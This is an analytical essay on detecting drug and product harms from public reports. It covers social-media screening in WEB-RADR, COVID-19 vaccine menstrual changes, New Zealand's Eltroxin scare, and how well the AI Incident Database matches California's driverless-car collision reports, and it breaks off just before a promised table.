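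### What WEB-RADR found

Researchers had reason to be optimistic when the project began its tests. Powell (2016), who worked at GlaxoSmithKline, and his co-authors thought existing methods could filter out enough of the noise in social media to make it usable for safety surveillance.

Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) ran the main test, reported in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*. They collected about 6.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 that named any of 75 drugs. Software scored each post on how closely it resembled an account of a side effect, and about 690,000 posts (11%) passed the threshold that Lee and colleagues list for the study.

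To find out whether the posts contained useful signals, the team checked them against two lists of confirmed harms. One had 200 safety signals that the project itself had validated, and the other had 62 changes that the FDA had made to drug labels. Each entry had an index date, roughly when the problem became official, so the team could see whether posts would have revealed it sooner. They ran the same statistics on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of spontaneous reports, for the same three years. Some of the statistics were closely related to the reporting odds ratio, and others were just counts of posts or reports.

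Caster and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen real signal above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, list of 200 signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| AUC, list of 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
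| Found before the index date, of 200 signals | 31 (16%) at best | 66 (33%) |
| Found before the index date, of 62 label changes | 4 (6%) at best | 17 (27%) |

No method did meaningfully better than chance on the posts. Some of the 31 early detections were therefore probably luck, since a method that flags pairs almost at random will sometimes flag a real one early.

VigiBase did not do very well either, detecting two-thirds of the signals on the longer list only after their index dates. The comparison may also favour VigiBase, because many official signals begin as spontaneous reports, which are what it collects. This could explain why VigiBase did better than Twitter and Facebook, but I don't think it explains why they did no better than chance.

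The project also looked at 42,721 posts from 407 patient forums. The posts yielded more of the drug–event pairs than Twitter and Facebook did, but yielded them later than VigiBase did.

Caster and colleagues concluded that broad statistical screening of Twitter and Facebook "performs poorly" and should not take resources from other safety work. Van Stekelenborg and colleagues repeated this advice in the project's final recommendations, published in 2019. According to Golder and colleagues, the project team acknowledged shortcomings in its software for recognising side effects and made an exception for neglected topics such as the use of medicines in pregnancy, where posts could be a valuable source.

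### Why broad screening does poorly

A large set of posts can hide a signal that a smaller set would show. Suppose people post 100 genuine accounts of side effects from drug X, 20 of which concern event Y, and 1,700 genuine accounts for all other drugs, 100 of which concern event Y. Suppose the software also picks up nine false accounts for every genuine one, and 6% of the false ones mention event Y, whatever the drug.

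| | Y with drug X | Other events with drug X | Y with other drugs | Other events with other drugs | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts only | 20 | 80 | 100 | 1,600 | 4 (2.4–6.8) |
| Genuine and false accounts | 74 | 926 | 1,018 | 15,982 | 1.25 (0.98–1.60) |

The analyst now has ten times as many posts but can no longer detect the signal. The share of false accounts was even higher than nine in ten in one study in Tricco and colleagues' review, where drug-safety experts confirmed fewer than 2% of the side effects that AETracker, a commercial product, had flagged.

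False reports can also create signals. If software repeatedly records the condition a drug treats as a side effect of the drug, insomnia will look like a reaction to sleeping pills, with a very large odds ratio.

The other difficulty is that people hardly mention most drugs on social media. Zhou and Hultgren collected more than 40,000 tweets over 13 months. They wanted at least 100 relevant tweets for each of ten drugs but fell short for five. They found three relevant tweets about atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and none about amlodipine, which lowers blood pressure. Over the same period, the FDA's database, FAERS, had 6,588 reports on atorvastatin and 3,192 on amlodipine. Zhou and Hultgren suspect this is because both drugs go mainly to older people, few of whom used Twitter.

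New drugs, for which regulators most need early warning, have the same problem. Teriflunomide went on sale in March 2014, and by the end of 2015 the French forums contained 41 messages about possible side effects, spread over 33 different events. That averages just over one message per event, well short of the usual threshold of three.

### Earlier than what?

A researcher can start from a particular warning and look for posts that came before it, instead of screening everything. Pierce, Bouri and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals*, did this for ten products with recent FDA safety alerts. They collected 935,246 posts from March 2009 to October 2014, about a quarter of which were spam. A classifier flagged 98,252 posts that resembled accounts of side effects, and the team selected 13 for doctors to assess. The doctors considered the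 product at least a possible cause in six.

Those posts concerned two products. One was dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug that the FDA linked to vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, in April 2012. The first relevant post appeared 16 months earlier, in December 2010, but FAERS had received its first report in July 2010, five months before the post. The other product was a Banana Boat sunscreen that burned people's skin. The first post about it appeared 17 days before the first FAERS report.

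The dronedarone post appeared well over a year before the regulator acted, but after the regulator had received its first report of the problem. Regulators often take years to move from a first report to a warning, so a post can easily precede the warning without adding anything new.

This weakens the more striking claims in the review by Lee and colleagues. They found 14 studies that had looked for posts preceding drug withdrawals, label changes or "black box" warnings (the FDA's strongest). Nine reported finding such posts, from three months to nine years ahead. The nine-year figure comes from a study of memory and thinking problems in people taking statins, which compared forum posts with the FDA's 2012 label change. It would be more useful to know how many reports the FDA had received by the time those posts appeared.

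Researchers who start from a known harm also benefit from hindsight. In another of the nine studies, the evidence was a single forum post about a woman with heart-valve disease, written seven months before the French drug benfluorex left the market. Anyone who knows what to look for can find such a post, but an analyst at the time would have had to pick it out from posts about every other drug and symptom.

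The better evidence in the review is about sibutramine, a weight-loss drug that regulators withdrew because of heart attacks and strokes. Chee and colleagues used messages from Yahoo health groups to rank drugs by risk, and sibutramine came fifth although it was not on the official watchlist at the time. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared 270 reviews of the drug on the site AskaPatient with 7,383 FAERS reports. Mentions of heart problems in the reviews helped to predict FAERS reports 11 months later. This is the right comparison, though 270 reviews is a small sample.

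### Health forums and general platforms

Eight of the nine successful studies in the 2021 review used health forums and similar specialised sites. People write longer posts there, mostly about their own treatment, so software has less irrelevant material to filter out.

The French forum study reported a much better result than WEB-RADR, with an AUC of up to 0.85, but it measured something easier. Kürzinger and colleagues, several of whom worked for Sanofi, the maker of all three drugs, treated VigiBase as the right answer and checked how well the forums agreed with it, using only the 422 drug–event pairs that appeared in both. VigiBase contained 7,618 pairs for these drugs, so the forums had nothing on about 94% of them. Even among the shared pairs, the forums missed between half and 71% of VigiBase's signals, depending on the statistical threshold.

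At the threshold most favourable to the forums, 32 signals appeared in both sources. The forums had 12 of them first, VigiBase had 16 first, and 4 tied. At other thresholds, the forums were first for 21% to 33% of signals. VigiBase had a head start, because the forum messages went back only to 2005, when doctors had already been prescribing zolpidem for years. Finding 12 signals earlier from a free source is a respectable result, but it falls well short of showing that forums can find harms that nobody has reported.

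Golder and colleagues' larger review appears more encouraging. It covered 60 studies published since 2017 that compared social media with another source. Researchers supported using social media as a supplement in 47 of them, called for better methods first in 8 and opposed its use in 5. These are counts of researchers' opinions, however, and the reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies. Researchers can also disagree about how to classify a study. Golder and colleagues list the study by Pierce and colleagues as one that found side effects earlier, while Lee and colleagues put it among the modest or negative results.

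Twenty-four of the 60 studies reported new or unexpected side effects. Some of these looked new only because several teams checked their findings against SIDER, a database of drug-label side effects that was last updated in 2015. Golder and colleagues note that fewer effects look new when researchers use current sources. In the French forums, 123 drug–event pairs were missing from VigiBase, but each came from a single message, and some were coding errors such as "weight".

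### Which harms people post about

The sources differ most in how serious the reported harms are. Duh and colleagues found that 2.5% of the AskaPatient reviews that mentioned pain with atorvastatin described something serious, against 38.2% of the FAERS reports. The people posting were also about ten years younger on average. In the French study, most of the signals that appeared first in VigiBase were serious medical events, probably because patients with such events see a doctor, who may then report them, and because patients who are unconscious or dead can't post.

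Posts are better for finding effects that make daily life unpleasant but don't put people in hospital. For the steroid prednisone, the five most common complaints in FAERS were that the drug did not work, tiredness, breathlessness, nausea and diarrhoea. On Twitter, Zhou and Hultgren found that a quarter of the relevant tweets were about insomnia and almost a quarter were about increased appetite. Others complained of weight gain and "moon face", a swelling of the face. Doctors already know about these effects, but a regulator who read only the top FAERS complaints would miss them. Anonymity may also make people more willing to mention sexual problems or incontinence, though these comparisons did not measure embarrassment.

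*Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums*, from a French project called Vigi4Med, compared forum posts with the national database and found more unexpected reactions in the posts but less information about each. A regulator who receives a report can call the doctor to ask about the dose, the dates and the patient's other medicines, which is usually impossible with a three-year-old post from an anonymous account.

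Posts therefore help most with mild reactions, which people report least. They help much less with the serious reactions that also go unreported. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, a later French study, accordingly treats posts as a secondary source, useful for following new reactions or strengthening a signal already found in spontaneous reports.

### Would better language software have changed the result?

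Golder and colleagues blame much of WEB-RADR's failure on its software, which recognised side effects mainly by matching words against a list. They consider this a very basic method even for its time. Their criticism is reasonable, because a list compiled from drug labels will contain "blurred vision" but not "googly eyed". Matching against such a list will also mostly find side effects that its compilers already knew about, which makes it poorly suited to finding new ones.

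Language models largely remove this handicap, because they can work out what an unfamiliar phrase means from its context. Golder and colleagues cite a system that Xia built in 2022 on BERT, an early language model. It scored 0.944 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. They also list it among the studies that found side effects earlier, although the comparison was with official safety announcements and so has the weakness described above. Models have improved a lot since BERT. In a July interview with Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, Tyagi, an industry specialist, described companies using AI tools to collect and interpret posts from Facebook, Reddit and online forums. European guidelines already require companies to monitor the online channels they run themselves, according to *Analysis of Patient Narratives in Disease Blogs on the Internet*, but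 Tyagi saw no concerted effort by regulators to go further.

More accurate reading would not necessarily reveal new side effects, however, because software cannot find accounts that nobody wrote. Several of these studies used human readers, and a careful human reader is a fair stand-in for a very good language model. Zhou and Hultgren read the tweets themselves and found only three about atorvastatin and none about amlodipine. Coloma and colleagues read all 2,537 of their rosiglitazone posts and found 10 personal accounts. The result from Pierce and colleagues is less clear, because a classifier chose which posts the doctors saw, and a better one might have found more than six.

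A language model can read far more posts than people can, and with fewer mistakes than a word list. At the rate Coloma and colleagues found, a million posts would contain almost 4,000 personal accounts, which no regulator would pay staff to find by hand. Accuracy would also help the statistics. In the example of drug X, cutting the false accounts from nine for every genuine one to one for every ten genuine ones would bring the odds ratio back up from 1.25 to about 3.7. The gain should be largest for popular drugs and for effects that people notice and talk about. It would be small for a drug like teriflunomide, which had 41 messages in its first two years.

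A fair test of whether a current model can find side effects early in social media posts would have to use harms that became known only after the model's training data ended. The researchers would also have to record every alarm before anyone knew which were right. Running the model over WEB-RADR's 6.3 million posts, to see whether it finds the same 262 signals and label changes before their index dates, could give it an unfair advantage. The training data of a model trained in 2026 probably covers those label changes, so the model might recognise a vague complaint as a side effect using information that an analyst in 2013 did not have.

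## When patients' accounts ran ahead of official reports, and when publicity misled

Software that screens millions of posts for unknown side effects has a poor record, but sometimes enough patients describe the same problem in public that researchers and regulators have to look into it. In 2021, people wrote that their periods had changed after COVID-19 vaccination, and they turned out to be at least partly right. In New zealand in 2008, the authorities received more than a thousand reports about a reformulated thyroid tablet, but the tablet passed almost every test. During either episode, an official could not have told from the number of reports alone whether the product was causing the reported problems.

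### Periods after COVID-19 vaccination

Early in 2021, people began to describe unexpectedly heavy periods after vaccination, or bleeding when they did not normally have periods at all. The manufacturers had no data on these changes. According to *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* (Lee, Junkins and colleagues, 2022), vaccine trials typically monitor participants closely for only about a week, and later follow-up does not ask about periods. The close monitoring therefore covers only part of a typical menstrual cycle.

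Doctors quoted in the press replied that there was "no biological mechanism" or "no data", or attributed the changes to stress. There were hardly any data, but only because few researchers had collected them. The few older studies suggested a link. One from 1913 had found menstrual irregularities in more than half of the women who received a typhoid vaccine. Lee and colleagues think the dismissals made matters worse, because opponents of vaccination were already presenting short-term changes in periods as a threat to fertility.

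The doctors had one good reason for caution, because irregular periods are common without vaccination. Between 14% and 25% of women of childbearing age have them, according to a review by Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA's *Vaxzevria (previously COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca)* (2025). If a country vaccinates ten million of these women, at least 1.4 million will have irregular periods whatever the vaccine does. A doctor who sees one such patient has no particular reason to suspect the vaccine, and 50,000 reports to a regulator are far fewer than coincidence could produce.

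Lee and colleagues launched their survey on Twitter on 7 April 2021. It spread to other platforms and then to the news, and 92,529 people had completed it by 29 June. The researchers excluded anyone who might have had COVID-19, which can itself disturb periods, and anyone not yet two weeks past full vaccination, leaving 39,129 people. Among those with regular periods, 42% reported heavier bleeding after vaccination and 44% reported no change. Of 238 postmenopausal respondents taking no hormones, 66% reported bleeding.

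We can learn very little from these percentages about vaccinated people in general. The survey would find heavier bleeding in 42% of respondents if 30% of vaccinated people had it and were 1.7 times as likely as everyone else to respond, or if only 10% had it and were 6.5 times as likely to respond. Lee and colleagues point out that people often avoid surveys about bad experiences, and that many respondents took part because they cared about the research. But many others found the survey while searching the web for an explanation of their own bleeding. The researchers state that their figures cannot show how common the changes were.

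The survey was more useful for showing what to study next. Over half of respondents with regular periods dated the change to more than a week after their first dose, by which time a trial would have stopped monitoring them closely. People who had a fever after the vaccine were more likely to report heavier bleeding. People on hormonal contraception, whose cycles depend much less on their own ovaries, reported it about as often as others. Lee and colleagues thought this suggested that the vaccine acted through inflammation in the womb rather than through ovarian hormones. These patterns came from volunteers, so they could be wrong, but other researchers could test them.

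### The long wait for a comparison

Official systems were receiving the same accounts. By June 2021 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, had reviewed the reports sent to its Yellow Card scheme, the British counterpart of VAERS, and found that the evidence did not suggest an increased risk (*COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021). In Australia, a routine statistical analysis of reports from March to June flagged several menstrual bleeding terms for the Pfizer vaccine and bleeding after menopause for AstraZeneca's. The TGA finished reviewing these flags on 20 August.

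The formal systems therefore picked up the menstrual changes within months of the first posts, but it then took more than a year to establish whether the vaccines were responsible. Extra reports did little to help. The Yellow Card total passed 30,000 by 2 September 2021, according to BMJ Group's *Link between menstrual changes after covid-19 vaccination is plausible*, and later 36,000. These reports were not enough because periods vary naturally and the MHRA collects no comparison data from unvaccinated people, as the immunologist Victoria Male explained in *Menstruation and covid-19 vaccination*.

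The totals also varied widely between countries. Lareb's *Menstrual disorders and postmenopausal bleeding and COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) gives 17,735 reports to the Dutch monitoring centre by 1 December 2021, or about one for every thousand people in the Netherlands. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women’s Health Study* gives just over 11,000 reports to VAERS by April 2022, or about one for every 30,000 Americans. The two systems may have counted slightly different things, but a thirtyfold gap must mostly reflect differences in who reports and how easy reporting is. The CDC's v-safe programme, which sent vaccinated people health questionnaires by phone, collected accounts from 62,679 people, far more than VAERS. More than four-fifths of these accounts concerned the timing of periods and about two-thirds their severity, according to *Menstrual Disorders Following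 Covid 19 Vaccination in Women of Reproductive Age* (2025).

Progress came from studies that had a baseline. The same review describes a cohort of 9,652 people whose cycles researchers could compare before and after vaccination. When people received an mRNA vaccine before ovulation, that cycle was about one day longer than usual after a first dose and 1.4 days longer after a second. These averages could hide much longer delays in a few people. A Norwegian cohort, cited by Lee and colleagues, found more reports of heavier and longer periods, and these changes lasted two or three months.

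The evidence on bleeding was less clear than the evidence on cycle length. *COVID-19 and abnormal uterine bleeding* (2024) describes a study of 7,401 vaccinated and 2,154 unvaccinated people who had recorded at least four cycles in an app. The number of heavy-bleeding days did not differ between the groups. About 34.5% of the unvaccinated people also reported more bleeding than before, which is not far below the 42% in the Twitter survey. The two studies asked different questions, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. But the unvaccinated group's reports show that a survey of only vaccinated people can pick up many cases of heavier bleeding that the vaccine did not cause.

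The EMA's safety committee assessed missed periods and heavy bleeding separately. In June 2022 it found no link between mRNA vaccines and missed periods but kept heavy bleeding under review, according to the Belgian regulator AFMPS's *PRAC June 2022 update of COVID-19 vaccins and new safety information* (2022). At its 24–27 October 2022 meeting, the committee recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a side effect of unknown frequency for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, according to the EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee* (2022). That was more than 18 months after the survey opened. Even in 2025, Dorjee, Sadoff and colleagues described the relationship as unclear in *Menstrual disturbance associated with COVID-19 vaccines*, partly because researchers had measured different outcomes.

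### New Zealand's thyroid tablet

Eltroxin is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid take every day, usually for life. In mid-2007 its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, began distributing a new version in New Zealand, according to bpac's *New formulation of Eltroxin*. About 70,000 people there took the drug. The hormone was the same and came from the same Austrian factory, but the company had replaced most of the other ingredients, and the 100-microgram tablet had changed from yellow to white. No other brand was on regular supply, so patients who felt worse could not easily switch.

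The counts below come from two publications by Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator. They are *The Eltroxin formulation change* (2008), an analysis by M. Tatley, director of the national monitoring centre, and *Eltroxin update* (2009).

| Period | Reports | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to October 2006, old tablet | 14 | 0.03 |
| October 2007 to mid-June 2008, new tablet before the main news coverage | 41 | 5 |
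| Mid-June to end of August 2008, after the coverage began | 622 | about 250 |
| September to December 2008 | about 720 | about 180 |

The jump in June 2008 is hard to explain without publicity. Patients had been switching to the new tablet for months as pharmacies used up the old stock, and the tablet did not change that month. In the first weeks, a disproportionate number of reports came from Southland, a thinly populated region whose local newspaper had taken up the story. Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, compared the month before and the month after each of three television stories. The median number of adverse events reported per day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. After the second, only the symptoms mentioned on television increased significantly. The third story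 had little effect on the total.

Publicity can increase reports in several ways, an effect called stimulated reporting. It can prompt people to report a real reaction they would otherwise have kept to themselves. It can lead them to blame a drug for tiredness they would have had anyway. It can also make them feel ill because they expect to, which doctors call a nocebo effect. A regulator can't distinguish these three cases from the monthly count, and only the first provides evidence about the drug.

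### Was anything wrong with the tablet?

Medsafe's *Media statement* (2008), published by Scoop, reported that independent laboratory tests found that the tablets contained the right amount of hormone, dissolved properly and had no unexpected impurities. Before approval, a separate study had compared how well the body absorbed the hormone by giving 36 healthy volunteers a single large dose of the new tablet and, on another occasion, of an older one. Regulators accept two tablets as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between their absorption measurements lies between 80% and 125%. Medsafe's *Eltroxin Formulation Change* (2013) reports that every measure passed except the peak hormone level after subtracting what the body makes itself, for which the interval was 77% to 89%. Medsafe accepted this because levothyroxine stays in the body for days, so the total absorbed matters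 much more than the peak.

For the total absorbed, the interval after the same subtraction was 82% to 98%. That passes, but the whole interval is below 100%, so the new tablet probably delivered slightly less hormone on average than the comparison tablet. Small differences matter with levothyroxine, and Medsafe expected a few patients to notice them. The volunteers were also healthy people aged 20 to 40, whereas the patients in the reports were mostly women, with an average age of 61.

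In a reply to *Thyroxine* (2009), an article that treated the episode as a health scare, the pharmacist who had championed the patients also objected that the study had used the European version of the old tablet for comparison, while New Zealanders had been taking one made in Canada. Medsafe's account confirms that the study used the European tablet. An independent British review still concluded that Medsafe had acted appropriately, according to Medsafe's *MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review* (2013), but Medsafe could have followed the approval rules even if some patients absorbed less of the drug from the new tablet.

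Tatley believed that "a real issue is apparent". In 92 reports the patient had improved after stopping the new tablet, and in 30 the symptoms had returned when the patient took it again. Drug-safety staff usually treat such a recurrence as strong evidence that the drug is the cause, but it is weaker evidence here because the patients knew which tablet they were taking and many had heard that it was making people ill. Tatley also noted that patients described their symptoms in their own words, with few stock phrases from the news. This suggests that they were sincere, but it does not rule out a nocebo effect, in which people feel real symptoms because they expect them.

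Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* that the coverage improved monitoring by bringing in some of the reports that are usually missing. This is possible, since the 1,384 reports received by the end of 2008 equal about 2% of the patients taking the drug, and it is believable that this many absorbed noticeably less hormone. Medsafe's statement in September 2008 that about 99% of patients had no major problems was less well supported, because Medsafe seems to have counted everyone who had not reported a problem as having none.

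Under-reporting cannot easily explain the symptoms, though. About half of the reports described tiredness, weight gain and other signs of too little thyroid hormone. Others described eye pain, blurred vision and headaches, which Tatley could not explain. Most likely, a modest number of patients needed a new dose or reacted to an ingredient, and publicity then prompted reports from a much larger number whose symptoms had other causes. Nobody can estimate the size of either group from the reports alone.

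### Separating a real effect from publicity

Reports that arrive before news coverage are better evidence than those that arrive after it. The centre had received only 14 Eltroxin reports in the previous three decades, so the 41 early reports are a better reason to suspect the tablet than the 622 that followed. The manufacturer had written to health professionals twice about the change, which may have prompted some of the early reports. Tatley found thyroid-type symptoms throughout the period, while eye problems and headaches became a feature of the later reports. This is roughly what one would expect if a small real problem had led to a larger scare, although more reports will also contain more kinds of symptom.

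Reports that follow publicity can still be true, because publicity often follows a real discovery. In March 2021 German media reported that AstraZeneca's vaccine might cause rare blood clots in the brain, a risk that proved real. Visits for headache then surged at a hospital in Essen, according to *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis*. People who have a clot and people who only fear one can come to the same emergency room in the same week, and doctors have to examine them to tell them apart.

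The particular symptoms reported can help distinguish a drug's effects from those of publicity. A drug usually affects only some parts of the body, whereas publicity increases reports of whatever symptoms the news mentioned. The EMA's separate findings on missed periods and heavy bleeding fit the first pattern, and the second Eltroxin story on television fits the other. Unusual events are also easier to interpret. Bleeding long after the menopause is much harder to dismiss as ordinary variation than a heavy period is, although a survey that attracts people who have bled will exaggerate how common it is just as badly.

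A comparison group is a more direct way to check for coincidence, but New Zealand did not have one because almost everyone changed tablets. Tatley asked 83 other national centres what they had seen. Only three replied, and none had seen anything on the same scale. The problem therefore looked peculiar to New Zealand until Denmark, which had approved the same reformulation, also received many reports. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Danish Pharmacovigilance Update* lists 386 reports of sleepiness and 329 of headache from the two years to October 2009. In France, a different reformulation of levothyroxine led patients to report about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, 42% of all those collected in the country that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. The repetition could mean that thyroid patients are unusually sensitive to a change of tablet, that scares about this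 drug start easily, or both.

The best evidence comes from records kept for other reasons. Someone who hears about menstrual changes in May may misremember how heavy her period was in March, but the news doesn't change the dates she had already logged in an app. For thyroid patients, the equivalent record is a routine blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone.

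The new Eltroxin arrived in Israel in February 2011, but news coverage of its side effects did not peak until October, which provided a test that New Zealand lacked. *A Natural Experiment in Mass Media Modulated Pharmacokinetics* (Kahan et al., 2013) examined the laboratory records of 18,106 patients. If the new tablet had been much weaker, TSH levels and the number of tests should have risen clearly within a couple of months. But average TSH rose only slightly, and testing did not jump until October and November.

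Among 1,140 patients whose thyroid levels had previously been stable, the share of tests in the target range then fell from 85% in February to 67.5% in December. The share with extremely high TSH, which usually means a patient has stopped taking the drug, rose from 0.5% to 3.8%. Kahan and colleagues read the doctors' notes for a small sample of these patients and found that almost all had decided on their own to stop.

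The records did not show exactly when each patient had switched to the new tablet, so they do not rule out a problem in a small minority, but they make it very unlikely that the tablet was failing most people. They also show that the scare itself did harm, since patients who stopped taking levothyroxine because of the news became measurably short of thyroid hormone.

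## Driverless cars: news-based incident records compared with mandatory reports

Few AI products leave records as useful for checking reports of harm as the Israeli blood tests were in the Eltroxin scare. Driverless cars in California come closest, because the state requires companies testing them to report collisions and mileage. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used those reports to check the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news. The number of driverless-car incidents in the database each month had almost no relation to the number of collisions companies reported.

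It is tempting to read this as a measure of how many harms the database misses, but the two sources count different things.

### What companies had to report

During the years Abraham and colleagues studied, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report, within ten days, any collision that hurt someone or damaged property, even if the damage was only a scratch. Human drivers usually have to report only crashes that cause an injury or about $1,000 of damage, and they often fail to do that. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to police.

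Companies also had to send California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report listing each time a safety driver took over from the software. These reports include the number of miles the test cars drove, which can serve as a denominator for calculating rates.

The rules changed on 28 April 2026. Companies now have to file a first collision report within five days and report mileage monthly or quarterly, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

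### A weak match

Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources from January 2019 to February 2025.

| | AI Incident Database | California collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| Events per month | 0–4 | 0–22 |
| Months classed as having no incident | 54% | None |
| Lasting shifts in level that software detected | 3 | 5 |

Only two of the shifts occurred in the same month in both sources. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

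The researchers also assigned each month to one of six risk phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", separately for each source, based on the size of the count and its recent trend. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

The paper gives the lowest monthly number of collisions as zero but also says there was at least one every month. It also counts 85 months in a period that has 74. If the 11 extra months came after the database records ended, they would have been counted as months without an incident, and the true share of such months would be 47%. The database would still match the state record poorly, because the state record has no empty months.

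The sources differed most clearly on Cruise, which together with its rival Waymo accounted for most of the state's collision reports. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, driverless-car incidents became slightly more frequent over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge in news coverage. The increase could easily be chance, but the database's monthly counts did not reflect the suspension of a major fleet.

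### How low is 0.123?

Small numbers explain part of the mismatch. The database averaged less than one driverless-car incident a month, and counts that small vary a lot by luck. Suppose it had recorded a purely random share p of the state's collisions. If the monthly number of collisions has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected correlation between the two counts is:

r = pσ / √(p(1 − p)μ + p²σ²)

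The state received about 10 reports a month. A standard deviation of 5 is a guess, but plausible given a maximum of 22. If p is 8%, the database would record 0.8 incidents a month, close to its actual average, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.42. The benchmark for the observed correlation of 0.123 is therefore roughly 0.4, not 1. The 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.33, so the database probably did worse than a random sample of collisions, but by less than a comparison with 1 would imply.

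The phase comparison also ruled out agreement in 46 of the 85 months, because it put any month with no database incident in a separate phase, "no evidenced occurrence", which never applied to the state records. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Kappa for those months alone would be about 0.15, which is still poor.

Slow reporting does not explain the database's weak match with the mandatory reports either. The mean delay between an incident and a news report about it was 170 days. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late articles must account for most of that average. The researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The best correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and it was not statistically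 significant. Two unrelated series would often reach about the same correlation in at least one of the 13 shifts.

The delay matters more to someone following the database in real time, because recent months will look too quiet until the late articles arrive.

### Two different kinds of event

Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 California collision reports from October 2014 to March 2026. In the largest group, 27.4% of the total, another vehicle hit a stopped driverless car from behind. Some of these crashes would probably have happened with a human driver too, so they would not belong in the database even if every newspaper covered them.

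The database also includes events other than California collisions. Abraham and colleagues' set of 75 incidents goes back to 2014 and covers several jurisdictions. It includes incidents involving Tesla cars with a human supervising and one involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Some entries also combine many events. The AI Incident Database's *autonomous vehicle systems* page lists a single incident in which Waymo cars reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that news reports and investigations often group similar driverless-car accidents without enough detail for editors to separate them.

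A rough calculation shows how much these definitions matter. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents. At 10 collisions a month, the state would have received about 480 reports over the same period, so the database appears to have captured 8% of them. But most of those collisions were probably minor. Teoh and colleagues read 736 crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22% of cases. If the same share applies to California's collisions, about 106 met that standard, and the database appears to have captured 37% of those.

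Both percentages are probably too high, because an unknown number of the 39 incidents were not California collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared only monthly totals. A real estimate of reporting sensitivity would require searching the database for each serious collision in the state's files, much as drug researchers matched hospital notes to regulators' reports.

The state's files also have a gap, because the ten-day rule covered only cars operating under testing permits. Waymo launched full-time commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023 (Abdelhalim, *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*). Federal rules cover commercial service too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 440 Waymo crashes in San Francisco and Los Angeles in federal reports from June 2025 to April 2026. That is almost half as many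 as the 970 state reports that Alam and colleagues analysed from more than eleven years. Unless Alam and colleagues' collection is badly incomplete, the state's files must lack many crashes from commercial service. The files are therefore a better check on the database before August 2023 than afterwards.

### What mileage adds

Collisions can become more frequent because the cars get worse or because they drive more. Dividing by mileage helps separate these causes. Abraham and colleagues divided the 39 incidents in the database by the 23.4 million test miles that companies reported for the same four years, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat over this period, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years.

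The estimated improvement is large but uncertain. If there were no real trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The data are also compatible with a rise of almost 0.9 incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than more danger per mile, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but these figures are too uncertain to establish it.

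The denominator is also too small, because the annual reports did not have to cover commercial service. Test mileage fell from 9,068,861 in the year to November 2023 (The Robot Report, *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, 2024) to 4,498,066 in the following year (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). Cruise had stopped, but Waymo was expanding its commercial service. Waymo's cars drove about 18.5 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to company figures cited by Teoh and colleagues.

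Adding those miles brings the four-year total to about 42 million and cuts the rate from 1.67 to about 0.9. It would probably also make the downward trend steeper, since most of the missing miles come at the end of the period. The correction supports the researchers' interpretation, but it doesn't address the incidents from outside California.

Federal crash reports show the effect of a denominator more clearly, because every crash in the table below involved the same company's cars. The crash counts and the first set of mileage estimates come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*. The last column uses the same total of 116 million miles but divides it between the cities differently.

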